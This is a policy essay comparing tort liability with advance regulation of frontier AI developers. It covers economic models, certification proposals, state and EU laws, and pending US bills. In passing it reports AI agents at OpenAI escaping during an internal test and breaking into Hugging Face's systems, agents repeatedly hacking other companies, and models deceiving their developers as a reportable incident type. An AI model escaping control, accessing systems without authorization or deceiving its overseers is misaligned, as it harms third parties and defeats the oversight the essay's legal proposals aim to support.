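The best argument for liability is that injurers can know more than a regulator about the harm they might cause. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a numerical example. An accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes it, and injurers know their own figure. The least dangerous should spend about $69 on care and the most dangerous about $92. A regulator that can't tell them apart has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard is $86.12, which is too much for the least dangerous and too little for the most dangerous. Under liability, everyone would choose the right amount, as long as they could pay for the harm and were always sued for it.

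Frontier developers know much more about their models than officials do, so this factor favors liability for AI too. But a single standard does less damage when companies are alike, and the few companies that train frontier models use broadly similar methods. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as what their intelligence agencies have learned about attempts to make biological weapons. And developers can underestimate the dangers of their own models.

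When the possible harm is catastrophic, rules have an advantage over liability because a developer may be able to pay a fine but not the damages. Ramakrishnan's developer has $5 billion and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability, it chooses the basic safety regime, at an expected cost of $60 million including damages, over the much safer comprehensive regime, which would cost it $205 million. If a rule required the comprehensive regime and an inspector had an even chance of catching a violation, a $290 million fine would add $145 million to the expected cost of the basic regime and close the gap. The developer could easily pay that fine. Fines for skipping a precaution can be this small because inspectors can find violations every year, whereas courts can award damages only after a catastrophe, which may never happen.

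The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favors rules, for similar reasons. An inspector can check whether a developer ran a test without having to trace an injury to a particular model. Shavell thinks society has roughly followed this logic in deciding what to regulate. When someone cuts down a tree and it falls on a neighbor's garage, the person responsible is easy to identify and can pay for the damage, so courts can handle it. Nuclear plants, dams and cancer-causing chemicals are heavily regulated, and they can cause harm that is hard to trace or that exceeds what their owners could pay. A chatbot that gives one customer bad advice is like the tree, but the same model could also help someone start a pandemic.

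Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while regulators also have to check companies that would never have had an accident. This matters less for frontier AI because there are few companies to check. Inspection and compliance costing $500 million a year would be worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

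### Using both

A legislature can use both liability and rules set in advance. In Shavell's model, when injurers must meet a minimum standard and also pay for harm, the more dangerous ones often do more than the standard requires because they have more to lose in court. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, so the safest injurers waste less money on precautions. The table shows the best standard for three combinations of assets and chance of being sued.

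| Injurer's assets | Chance of suit | Best standard alongside liability | Best approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Both |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Both |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Rules alone |

Without a standard, even the most dangerous injurers would spend only about $80 on care if they had $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued. Liability then adds nothing, and the standard goes back up to $86.12. A rich frontier developer resembles the injurer with $80,000 when it causes ordinary accidents that victims can trace, but it resembles the injurer with $60,000 when it risks a catastrophe.

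Liability can still be useful for large risks if regulators don't know about the best precautions. Suppose officials know enough to require Ramakrishnan's advanced regime, which costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 percent risk, but only developers understand the techniques behind the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 percent risk. A strictly liable developer with $5 billion in assets would adopt only the required regime. A developer with $40 billion would expect precautions and liability to cost it $250 million under the advanced regime and $240 million under the comprehensive one, so it would choose the comprehensive regime even though the rule doesn't require it.

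Shavell also considers a case where only the regulator knows whether a common danger adds nothing, $10,000 or $20,000 to the harm each injurer might cause. Injurers assume the average, $10,000. If they have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of facing suit, the best standard is $70 if the true figure is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If the danger adds nothing, the regulator should set no standard, because liability already makes injurers careful enough. An agency that collected incident reports from every AI developer might be in a similar position, since it could notice patterns that no single company could see.

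Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that negligence alone works badly when companies don't know what a court will consider reasonable care, which is another reason to combine liability with rules set in advance. A company may take less care in the hope that a court will accept it. If Ramakrishnan's developer thinks there is an even chance that a court would accept the basic regime, that regime costs it $10 million plus half of an expected $50 million in damages, or $35 million in total. The advanced regime costs $50 million, so the developer chooses the basic one. A rule requiring the advanced regime would prevent this. Kolstad and colleagues find that the regulator should still set its standard below the level it would need without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a paper with the same title, showed that the argument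 needs one more assumption, but they consider it a mild one.

*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion about deaths and serious injuries, which money can only partly compensate. It finds that negligence liability alone can be inefficient when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk, and that adding safety rules may help. Both kinds of problem arise with AI, because courts have barely begun to define reasonable care and the most serious harms are deaths.

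### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Most people in the debate over AI therefore want both liability and regulation, but disagree about which to rely on more. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. Tort law can adapt to new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence dozens of courts than one agency. It also gives developers a second reason to obey safety rules, which is especially useful when regulators have trouble detecting violations. But they point out that judges sometimes limit liability because it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate", and that tort law does little about harms such as election interference, which injure no particular person or property.

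Weil replied directly that liability should be the centerpiece. In Weil's view, the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and liability makes them pay. A regulator would have to learn which precautions work and keep its rules up to date, even though developers understand the technology better. As in the case against copying nuclear law, Weil argues that no rules could ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. Rules can spread established precautions but are bad at making companies invent new ones, whereas strict liability would give developers a reason to look for them.

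This is a good argument against a rulebook that describes a safe design. Milk producers can follow one because people know that pasteurization works, but AI safety has no equivalent. A rule can also require a developer to investigate a danger, let outsiders check the results, and hold a model back if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. An official can enforce that rule without knowing how to make AI safe. Liability doesn't supply the missing knowledge either, though it gives developers an incentive to look for it. For catastrophes that incentive is too weak, because developers could never cover the damages.

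Weil expects developers that face liability to adopt the most clearly worthwhile precautions without a rule requiring them. This is probably true of cheap precautions against ordinary accidents, but liability can fail to induce precautions against catastrophes, as when the developer in Ramakrishnan's example turns down the advanced regime. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would require a court to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

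Regulators need such an estimate too, as Weil points out, and they must make it before anyone has seen how the system fails, while a jury makes its estimate afterwards. But setting a rule often takes a much rougher estimate than setting an award. Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm. The test is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.025 percentage points. If some experts think it would cut the risk by 0.05 points and others think 5, they all support the test despite the hundredfold difference. A jury charging the developer for the risk it created by skipping the test would have to choose between $100 million and $10 billion.

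Rules lose this advantage when they are expensive. If delaying a model would cost society $2 billion, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than a full percentage point to be justified, and the same experts would disagree about whether to require it. Weil's point therefore applies best to the strictest rules, including the long delays that people most worried about catastrophe tend to want.

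The jury's better view of the risk is also less useful than it seems, because Weil's written proposal would require jurors to ignore much of what they learned from the accident. Shavell notes that liability usually has an advantage over a pollution tax because an official has to guess the damage in advance, while a court can measure harm that has already happened. Punitive damages for near misses lack this advantage, since nobody can measure a catastrophe that did not occur.

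Weil accepts that liability leaves gaps. Companies may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so Weil thinks some security rules and government help may be necessary. Publishing a model's weights might also call for direct regulation. Weil also admits that compulsory insurance is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. A developer that could not deploy a model without insurance would in effect need a license from an insurer.

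In a 2024 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 Ramakrishnan writes that these capabilities are now emerging and that regulation in advance is "urgently required". The reasons include insolvency and the way liability discourages developers from investigating risks. Legislatures could try to fix liability instead, for example by making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent investigators, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough.

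Regulators are often said to know too little, and relying on liability could make this worse. If officials depend on developers for information and liability makes developers reluctant to gather it, officials will learn less. A duty to investigate and report would help regulators, courts, insurers and the developers' own staff.

### Certification in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who went on to advise the White House on AI, distrusts both juries and regulators. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he objects that under a liability system the first real safety standards would come from "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic". The first case to reach trial would determine which subject those standards addressed, and one bad ruling could set American companies back by months in their competition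 with China. Victims would also sue whoever had the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's models. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the accident.

Ball's main concern is holding AI makers liable for their customers' misuse. Nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used a telephone, and Ball thinks AI will be a similarly basic technology, with too many uses for its makers to be held responsible for all of them. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water.

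The comparison with telephones is limited because a phone company doesn't listen to calls and can't refuse to carry the fraudulent ones, while a developer that runs its own model can monitor requests and train the model to refuse some of them. Ball also acknowledges that many of the older industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. And under negligence, a developer pays only for misuse that reasonable care would have prevented. As a reader of Ball's blog, Hyperdimensional, replied to him, somebody has to bear the loss, and an injured bystander who never dealt with the developer could have done much less to prevent it.

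Ball also does not want a single government regulator. He argues that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens would lobby it to slow the technology down. The regulator might also lack money. Ball says Congress has underfunded the federal office that enforces limits on AI chip exports, even though that office has bipartisan support.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private organizations to write safety standards. A developer could choose one, pass its yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or harm from the developer's own use of a model. So Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the July break-in, even if OpenAI had a certificate.

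Private certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a careless certifier's license. Every developer that used the certifier would then lose its protection, which would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if two or three certifiers covered the whole frontier industry, revoking one license would expose several of the country's most valuable companies to lawsuits at once. A commission might hesitate to do that, just as governments hesitate to let large banks fail.

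For misuse, the certificate would work much like a negligence rule whose standard the developer knows in advance. This is an improvement because, as shown earlier, Ramakrishnan's developer would give up on the advanced regime if it thought a jury was more than 40 percent likely to find it negligent anyway. With a certificate, it would not have to worry about the jury, so it would pay $50 million for the advanced regime rather than go without it and expect to lose $60 million.

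However, certification is worth only as much to a developer as the lawsuits it prevents. If the certifier demanded the comprehensive regime at $200 million, the developer would rather stay uncertified and risk the $60 million. Because the system is voluntary, insolvency weakens it just as it weakens liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that once meeting the standard protected developers from lawsuits, they would have less reason to exceed it, which could freeze safety practices at an early stage. Ball hopes that competition between certifiers would keep the standards improving. Ball also suggests removing or weakening the protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. This would leave developers liable for the worst misuse but make the certificate less valuable to them.

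### From SB 1047 to the present rules

California nearly adopted rules of this kind in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. An early version would have let the attorney general penalize violations before any harm occurred. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, asking him to drop most of this enforcement. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked and that officials would probably guess wrong. It preferred to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, with courts considering the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

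The letter's argument resembles Weil's and has the same weakness. Investors then valued Anthropic at less than $20 billion, so a catastrophe that did $200 billion of harm would have cost its owners less than a tenth of that amount. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models more broadly.

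| Law | In force | Main duties before any harm | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish reports on new models | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, and register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, and hire an independent auditor every year | $3 million per violation |
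| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, and assess and reduce their systemic risks | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The heaviest American duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York opened its registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce each of the three state laws, and none gives injured people a new right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. People can still bring ordinary negligence claims, and a developer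 that ignored its own published framework would be easier to portray as careless.

The state laws mostly let developers choose their own precautions, provided they disclose them. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But according to the law firm Akerman, California and New York still lack a clear way to check whether a developer follows its framework. Illinois will have auditors, but they will compare each company with its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily.

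The fines are also small. Ramakrishnan's developer would buy the comprehensive regime only if it expected a fine of at least about $290 million, but New York could fine it only $1 million for a first violation. SB 1047 would have come closer, with penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for each later one.

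Some of the duties also arise late. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shows that most of the incidents on New York's list involve harm that has already happened. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe counts even if nobody has been hurt. An escape like the one at OpenAI, which injured nobody, might therefore go unreported unless the agents had also deceived the company. California's list is nearly identical, although its largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

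The EU has much stronger powers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. A developer with $50 billion of turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion, far more than the cost of complying with even the comprehensive regime. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

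Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says Congress is unlikely to pass a comparable law soon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has opposed the states' efforts.

Anthropic has moved away from its 2024 position. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 partly to address concerns from Anthropic and others, clarifying who could carry out audits and how auditors should protect company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. In October 2026, Anthropic urged Newsom to back a power to block dangerous models in court, which would allow enforcement before harm and goes well beyond what SB 53 allows. Self-interest may explain part of Anthropic's change, but Ramakrishnan, who had no company to protect, moved in the same direction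 over the same two years.

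## What proposed laws would change

Ramakrishnan and Anthropic have moved toward rules set in advance, but the Trump administration prefers lawsuits. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide blame between a developer and a customer who gave the model its instructions.

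Members of Congress from both parties have written bills to settle such questions. Some would make it easier to sue developers, while others would protect developers that meet certain conditions. Congress has passed none of them, and any still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Strict liability above a threshold

In July 2026 a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI offered state legislatures two bills to copy. One of them, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, so claimants would not have to persuade a reluctant court that it is one. Developers would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following:

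- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, ten times the EU's threshold, and that control a general-purpose model capable of this much harm. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness because they can't see the evidence inside the developer's laboratory. Under the bill, they would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own, or rely on a contract that forces users into arbitration.

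Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models are added together over twelve months to determine whether they meet the threshold. A hundred separate suicides linked to a company's chatbots could therefore qualify as a catastrophe. But a family suing under the law would have to show that the company's models had caused at least 99 other deaths, perhaps while courts in several states were still considering those cases. An ordinary claim, which the bill still allows, would probably be quicker.

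The bill does not require developers to have insurance or money set aside, and it could make a poor developer less careful. Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion could drop from the advanced safety regime to the basic one, because taking care would no longer free it from paying damages. A developer with $40 billion would instead adopt the comprehensive regime, even if courts would have accepted the advanced one as reasonable care. The largest developers have more than $40 billion to lose, so the bill suits them better than it suits smaller ones.

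The bill would also make it harder to escape liability by giving a model away. A developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any copy or modified version causes within five years. In the earlier example, publishing the weights was cheaper for the developer because only 10 percent of victims could prove their case. If the harm were catastrophic but the proportions stayed the same, publishing would cost the developer more once more than about 27 percent of victims won. Strict liability would bring the success rate closer to that level because victims would not have to prove that publishing was careless, though they would still have to show whose weights the criminal had used.

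More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban models with public weights, arguing that these models strengthen defenses and make AI more transparent (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). For a developer that can't buy insurance against what strangers do with its model, five years of liability could have much the same effect as a ban.

When several frontier developers have contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any of them. Suppose one company trains a model, a second makes it more dangerous, and the model causes $200 billion of harm. A court assigns 90 percent of the blame to the second company, which has only $5 billion. The first would have to pay the other $195 billion, although its own share was $20 billion. The rule would help victims and make developers choose their partners carefully, but it would also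 produce the kind of result Ball objects to, in which the richest company pays for what others did. Cloud providers, ordinary users and small companies that adapt a frontier model would be exempt from the new liability, but not from existing law.

### Models as products

The other model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would establish that a frontier AI model is a product in any state that adopted the bill, even if the model kept learning after release or reached customers as an online service. The model's harmful outputs would count too, so courts could not separate the app from the ideas it expresses, as the judge did in *Garcia*. The developer would be the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else caused the harm by altering the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary fine-tuning would not qualify as such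 an alteration.

Courts would keep their existing tests for defects but would also consider three kinds of evidence:

- whether people could realistically monitor the model and stop it in time
- whether the developer had adequate protection against theft and misuse
- whether it had tested the model properly before release

A developer could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed regulations or industry practice. This rule makes sense if the whole industry is careless, but it may lead a careful developer that is unsure whether it has done enough to give up on expensive precautions.

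The bill also addresses the incentive not to investigate. Developers would have to keep records of their tests, incidents and safety decisions for six years. If they failed to produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt their case. In the earlier example, a developer chose not to check for a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm and cost $60 million to fix, because victims would win only one time in four. If the court's assumption raised the victims' chance of winning above 60 percent, checking for the flaw and fixing it would be cheaper. But the assumption could not raise the chance that far if fewer than 60 percent of victims learned that the model was involved. The company would also keep the records to itself until somebody sued, so the public would get no warning from them beforehand.

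Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal version in September 2025, the US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), which went to the Judiciary Committee. They argue in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the bill would make companies design AI systems safely instead of rushing them to market. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states.

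The US Senate's proposed *AI LEAD Act* would let claimants sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect even if it had taken "all possible care". For a careless design, the claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. Claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause.

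The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss, which existing negligence law mostly excludes. If an AI agent emptied someone's bank account, that person could therefore have a claim. Hugging Face might not have one for the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because it happened during an internal test and the bill judges a design by what was possible when the developer sold or distributed the product.

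The bill can be criticized as too broad. Its definition of an AI system has no minimum size or capability and would probably include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. Its definition of "harm" includes a highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". The sponsors state that the bill does not implicate expressive speech, but a chatbot distorts behavior mainly through what it writes, so developers would probably challenge this part under the First Amendment. The bill would not stop states from passing stronger protections. It would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm had already happened, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. This would help existing victims but could not affect how careful anyone was before the bill passed.

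Hawley's proposals go beyond liability. In the same week, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, according to Reason (2025).

### Agents that break into computers

The incidents involving escaped agents led to narrower proposals. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges over these break-ins under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees, arguing that a developer that has seen its agents hack other companies several times can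 hardly claim not to know they might do it again.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes a product that shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital emergency room. Paul Ohm, a law professor, testified that Congress should adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). By the next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

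The bill would amend the hacking statute to set different tests for developers and operators. According to 葉, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The developer test would largely remove the problem of proving what a company intended and make ignorance a weaker excuse.

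Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. This could deter them even when damages cannot, because an executive can go to prison even if the company could never pay for a catastrophe. But American law seldom imprisons people for what they should have known but didn't, and prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The threat of prison could also make staff more reluctant to write down what they find. The penalty would apply only to hacking, so it would not cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

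The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general act over attempts and conspiracies. That could bring some near misses into court. But an attempt normally requires intent, so it is unclear how a merely careless developer could commit one. Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help much, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more worried about competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst warned against falling behind, and Senator Rick Scott stressed the need to stay competitive. The White House had just obtained a safety pledge from AI executives, which Trump called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, replied that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

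On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). How much it would help them depends on whether the final version covers purely financial losses. On the same day, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

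Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had taken a more general approach in March with her draft Trump America AI Act. It would give AI developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This duty is close to ordinary negligence, but a federal statute could give claimants the same starting point in every state. PYMNTS reports that the draft would also phase out Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own output, so ending it might not change AI companies' liability for that output.

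### Immunity in return for disclosure

The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill from Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give AI developers immunity from some lawsuits over errors their products make while a doctor, lawyer or similar professional is using them to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the product's known limitations, the ways it can fail and the uses it suits, and keep this information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

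Lummis argued in a statement to NBC News that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give. This makes sense when a doctor can see that a recommendation is wrong, but less sense when a flaw harms one patient at each of a thousand hospitals, because each doctor sees a single case while the developer may be able to see the pattern. The victims would also have to claim against doctors, whose insurance is often capped at about a million dollars.

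The RISE Act would make developers less afraid to document the flaws they know about, since publishing them would protect the company. But it would remove much of the reason to fix them. A developer could disclose the $60 million flaw in the earlier example, leave it in place and owe nothing for the resulting errors. Disclosure would still prevent those errors if doctors read the warning and stopped using the product for that purpose. Since the Act covers only professional services, it would have little effect on liability for most catastrophes.

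An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed a much wider immunity in 2026. It would have protected developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", including 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, while OpenAI supported it, arguing that the bill focused on the most serious risks without keeping useful technology from people.

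The thresholds are almost the same as the Future of Life Institute's, but they have the opposite effect. If a model killed 100 people because its developer was careless, the developer would be strictly liable under one bill and immune under the other. With immunity, Ramakrishnan's developer would no longer risk losing $5 billion in a lawsuit. It would spend only enough on safety to avoid a finding of recklessness, which might be less than it would spend under the basic regime. Ball's certification proposal would at least make a developer pass an audit first. SB 315, the law Illinois adopted in July 2026, leaves ordinary negligence claims intact.

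### Overriding state law

Lawsuits against developers depend mostly on state law, so Congress could weaken liability by blocking state laws, even in a bill that doesn't mention damages. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release two major models in that time.

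Ordinary negligence applies to everyone, so it would probably survive such a ban. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill probably would not, because it singles out the development of frontier models. Courts would have to decide many cases in between, such as a state rule that makes negligence easier to prove against AI companies only. Until they did, developers could reasonably hope to escape claims that would otherwise succeed.

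In return, the draft would set national rules that apply before harm occurs. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits, and would face penalties if they failed to comply, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). These rules would do more to address delay and disclosure than any of the liability bills. The sponsors want one set of rules for the whole country, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some companies and members of Congress also opposed it, so many observers doubted it would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's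 *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

Blackburn's draft would override some state AI rules but let states provide stronger protection. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that it may leave general consumer protection law largely in place, which would undercut the goal of a single set of national rules.

Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill in October. It would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The reported terms cover when the government may step in, not who pays after harm. Acting before harm avoids the problems of slow lawsuits and insolvent defendants, but the word "imminent" could exclude improbable disasters, as it does in requests for injunctions. Critics called the proposal autocratic and said it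 would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

### Whether developers must show they can pay

Neither the Future of Life Institute's two bills nor the AI LEAD Act would require a developer to prove that it could pay for a catastrophe. The institute describes the possible harm as larger than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", but does not address whether the developer could absorb it. Legislators could fill this gap by requiring developers to carry insurance, if insurers would sell the policies and charge according to risk.

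The AI LEAD Act comes closest to testing a developer's ability to pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the injured person could sue the deployer (the company or person that used the model) for everything the developer would have owed. A deployer that did nothing wrong could leave the case only if the developer is a party to it and could pay "any likely judgment". A hospital buying AI from a start-up would have good reason to ask for proof of insurance before signing.

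Holding the deployer liable in the developer's place would work best for ordinary accidents where the deployer is large and the developer is small. In a $200 billion catastrophe, the deployer probably couldn't pay either, and the person running a published model might be a criminal with no money. The bill is also unclear about what happens if a developer is solvent when the trial begins but the verdict makes it insolvent. The deployer takes the developer's place only when the developer is not a party to the case, so victims might be unable to collect the rest of their damages.

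The table compares the main terms of each proposal with the four weaknesses of liability.

| Proposal | Delay | Insolvency | Escape from suit | Poor disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability model bill | Little change | Helps only if a richer developer shares liability | No need to prove fault | Little change |
| Product liability model bill | Settles the law sooner | Helps only if a richer company shares liability | Models count as products | Six years of records |
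| AI LEAD Act | Settles the law sooner | Deployer can replace an insolvent developer | Covers financial loss | Little change |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | May cover attempts | Possible prison sentences | Easier to prove, for hacking only | May discourage records |
| CLAIM Act draft | Little change | Little change | Easier for third parties to sue | Little change |
| Blackburn's duty of care | Little change | Little change | Federal duty of care | Little change |
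| RISE Act | Little change | Little change | Worse for professionals' clients | Publishes known flaws |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Little change | Little change | Worse for catastrophes | Publishes safety reports |
| Great American AI Act draft | Duties apply before harm | Penalties apply before harm | May block new state liability laws | Incident reports and audits |
| Anthropic's draft | Action against imminent risks | Action before losses occur | Little change | Little change |
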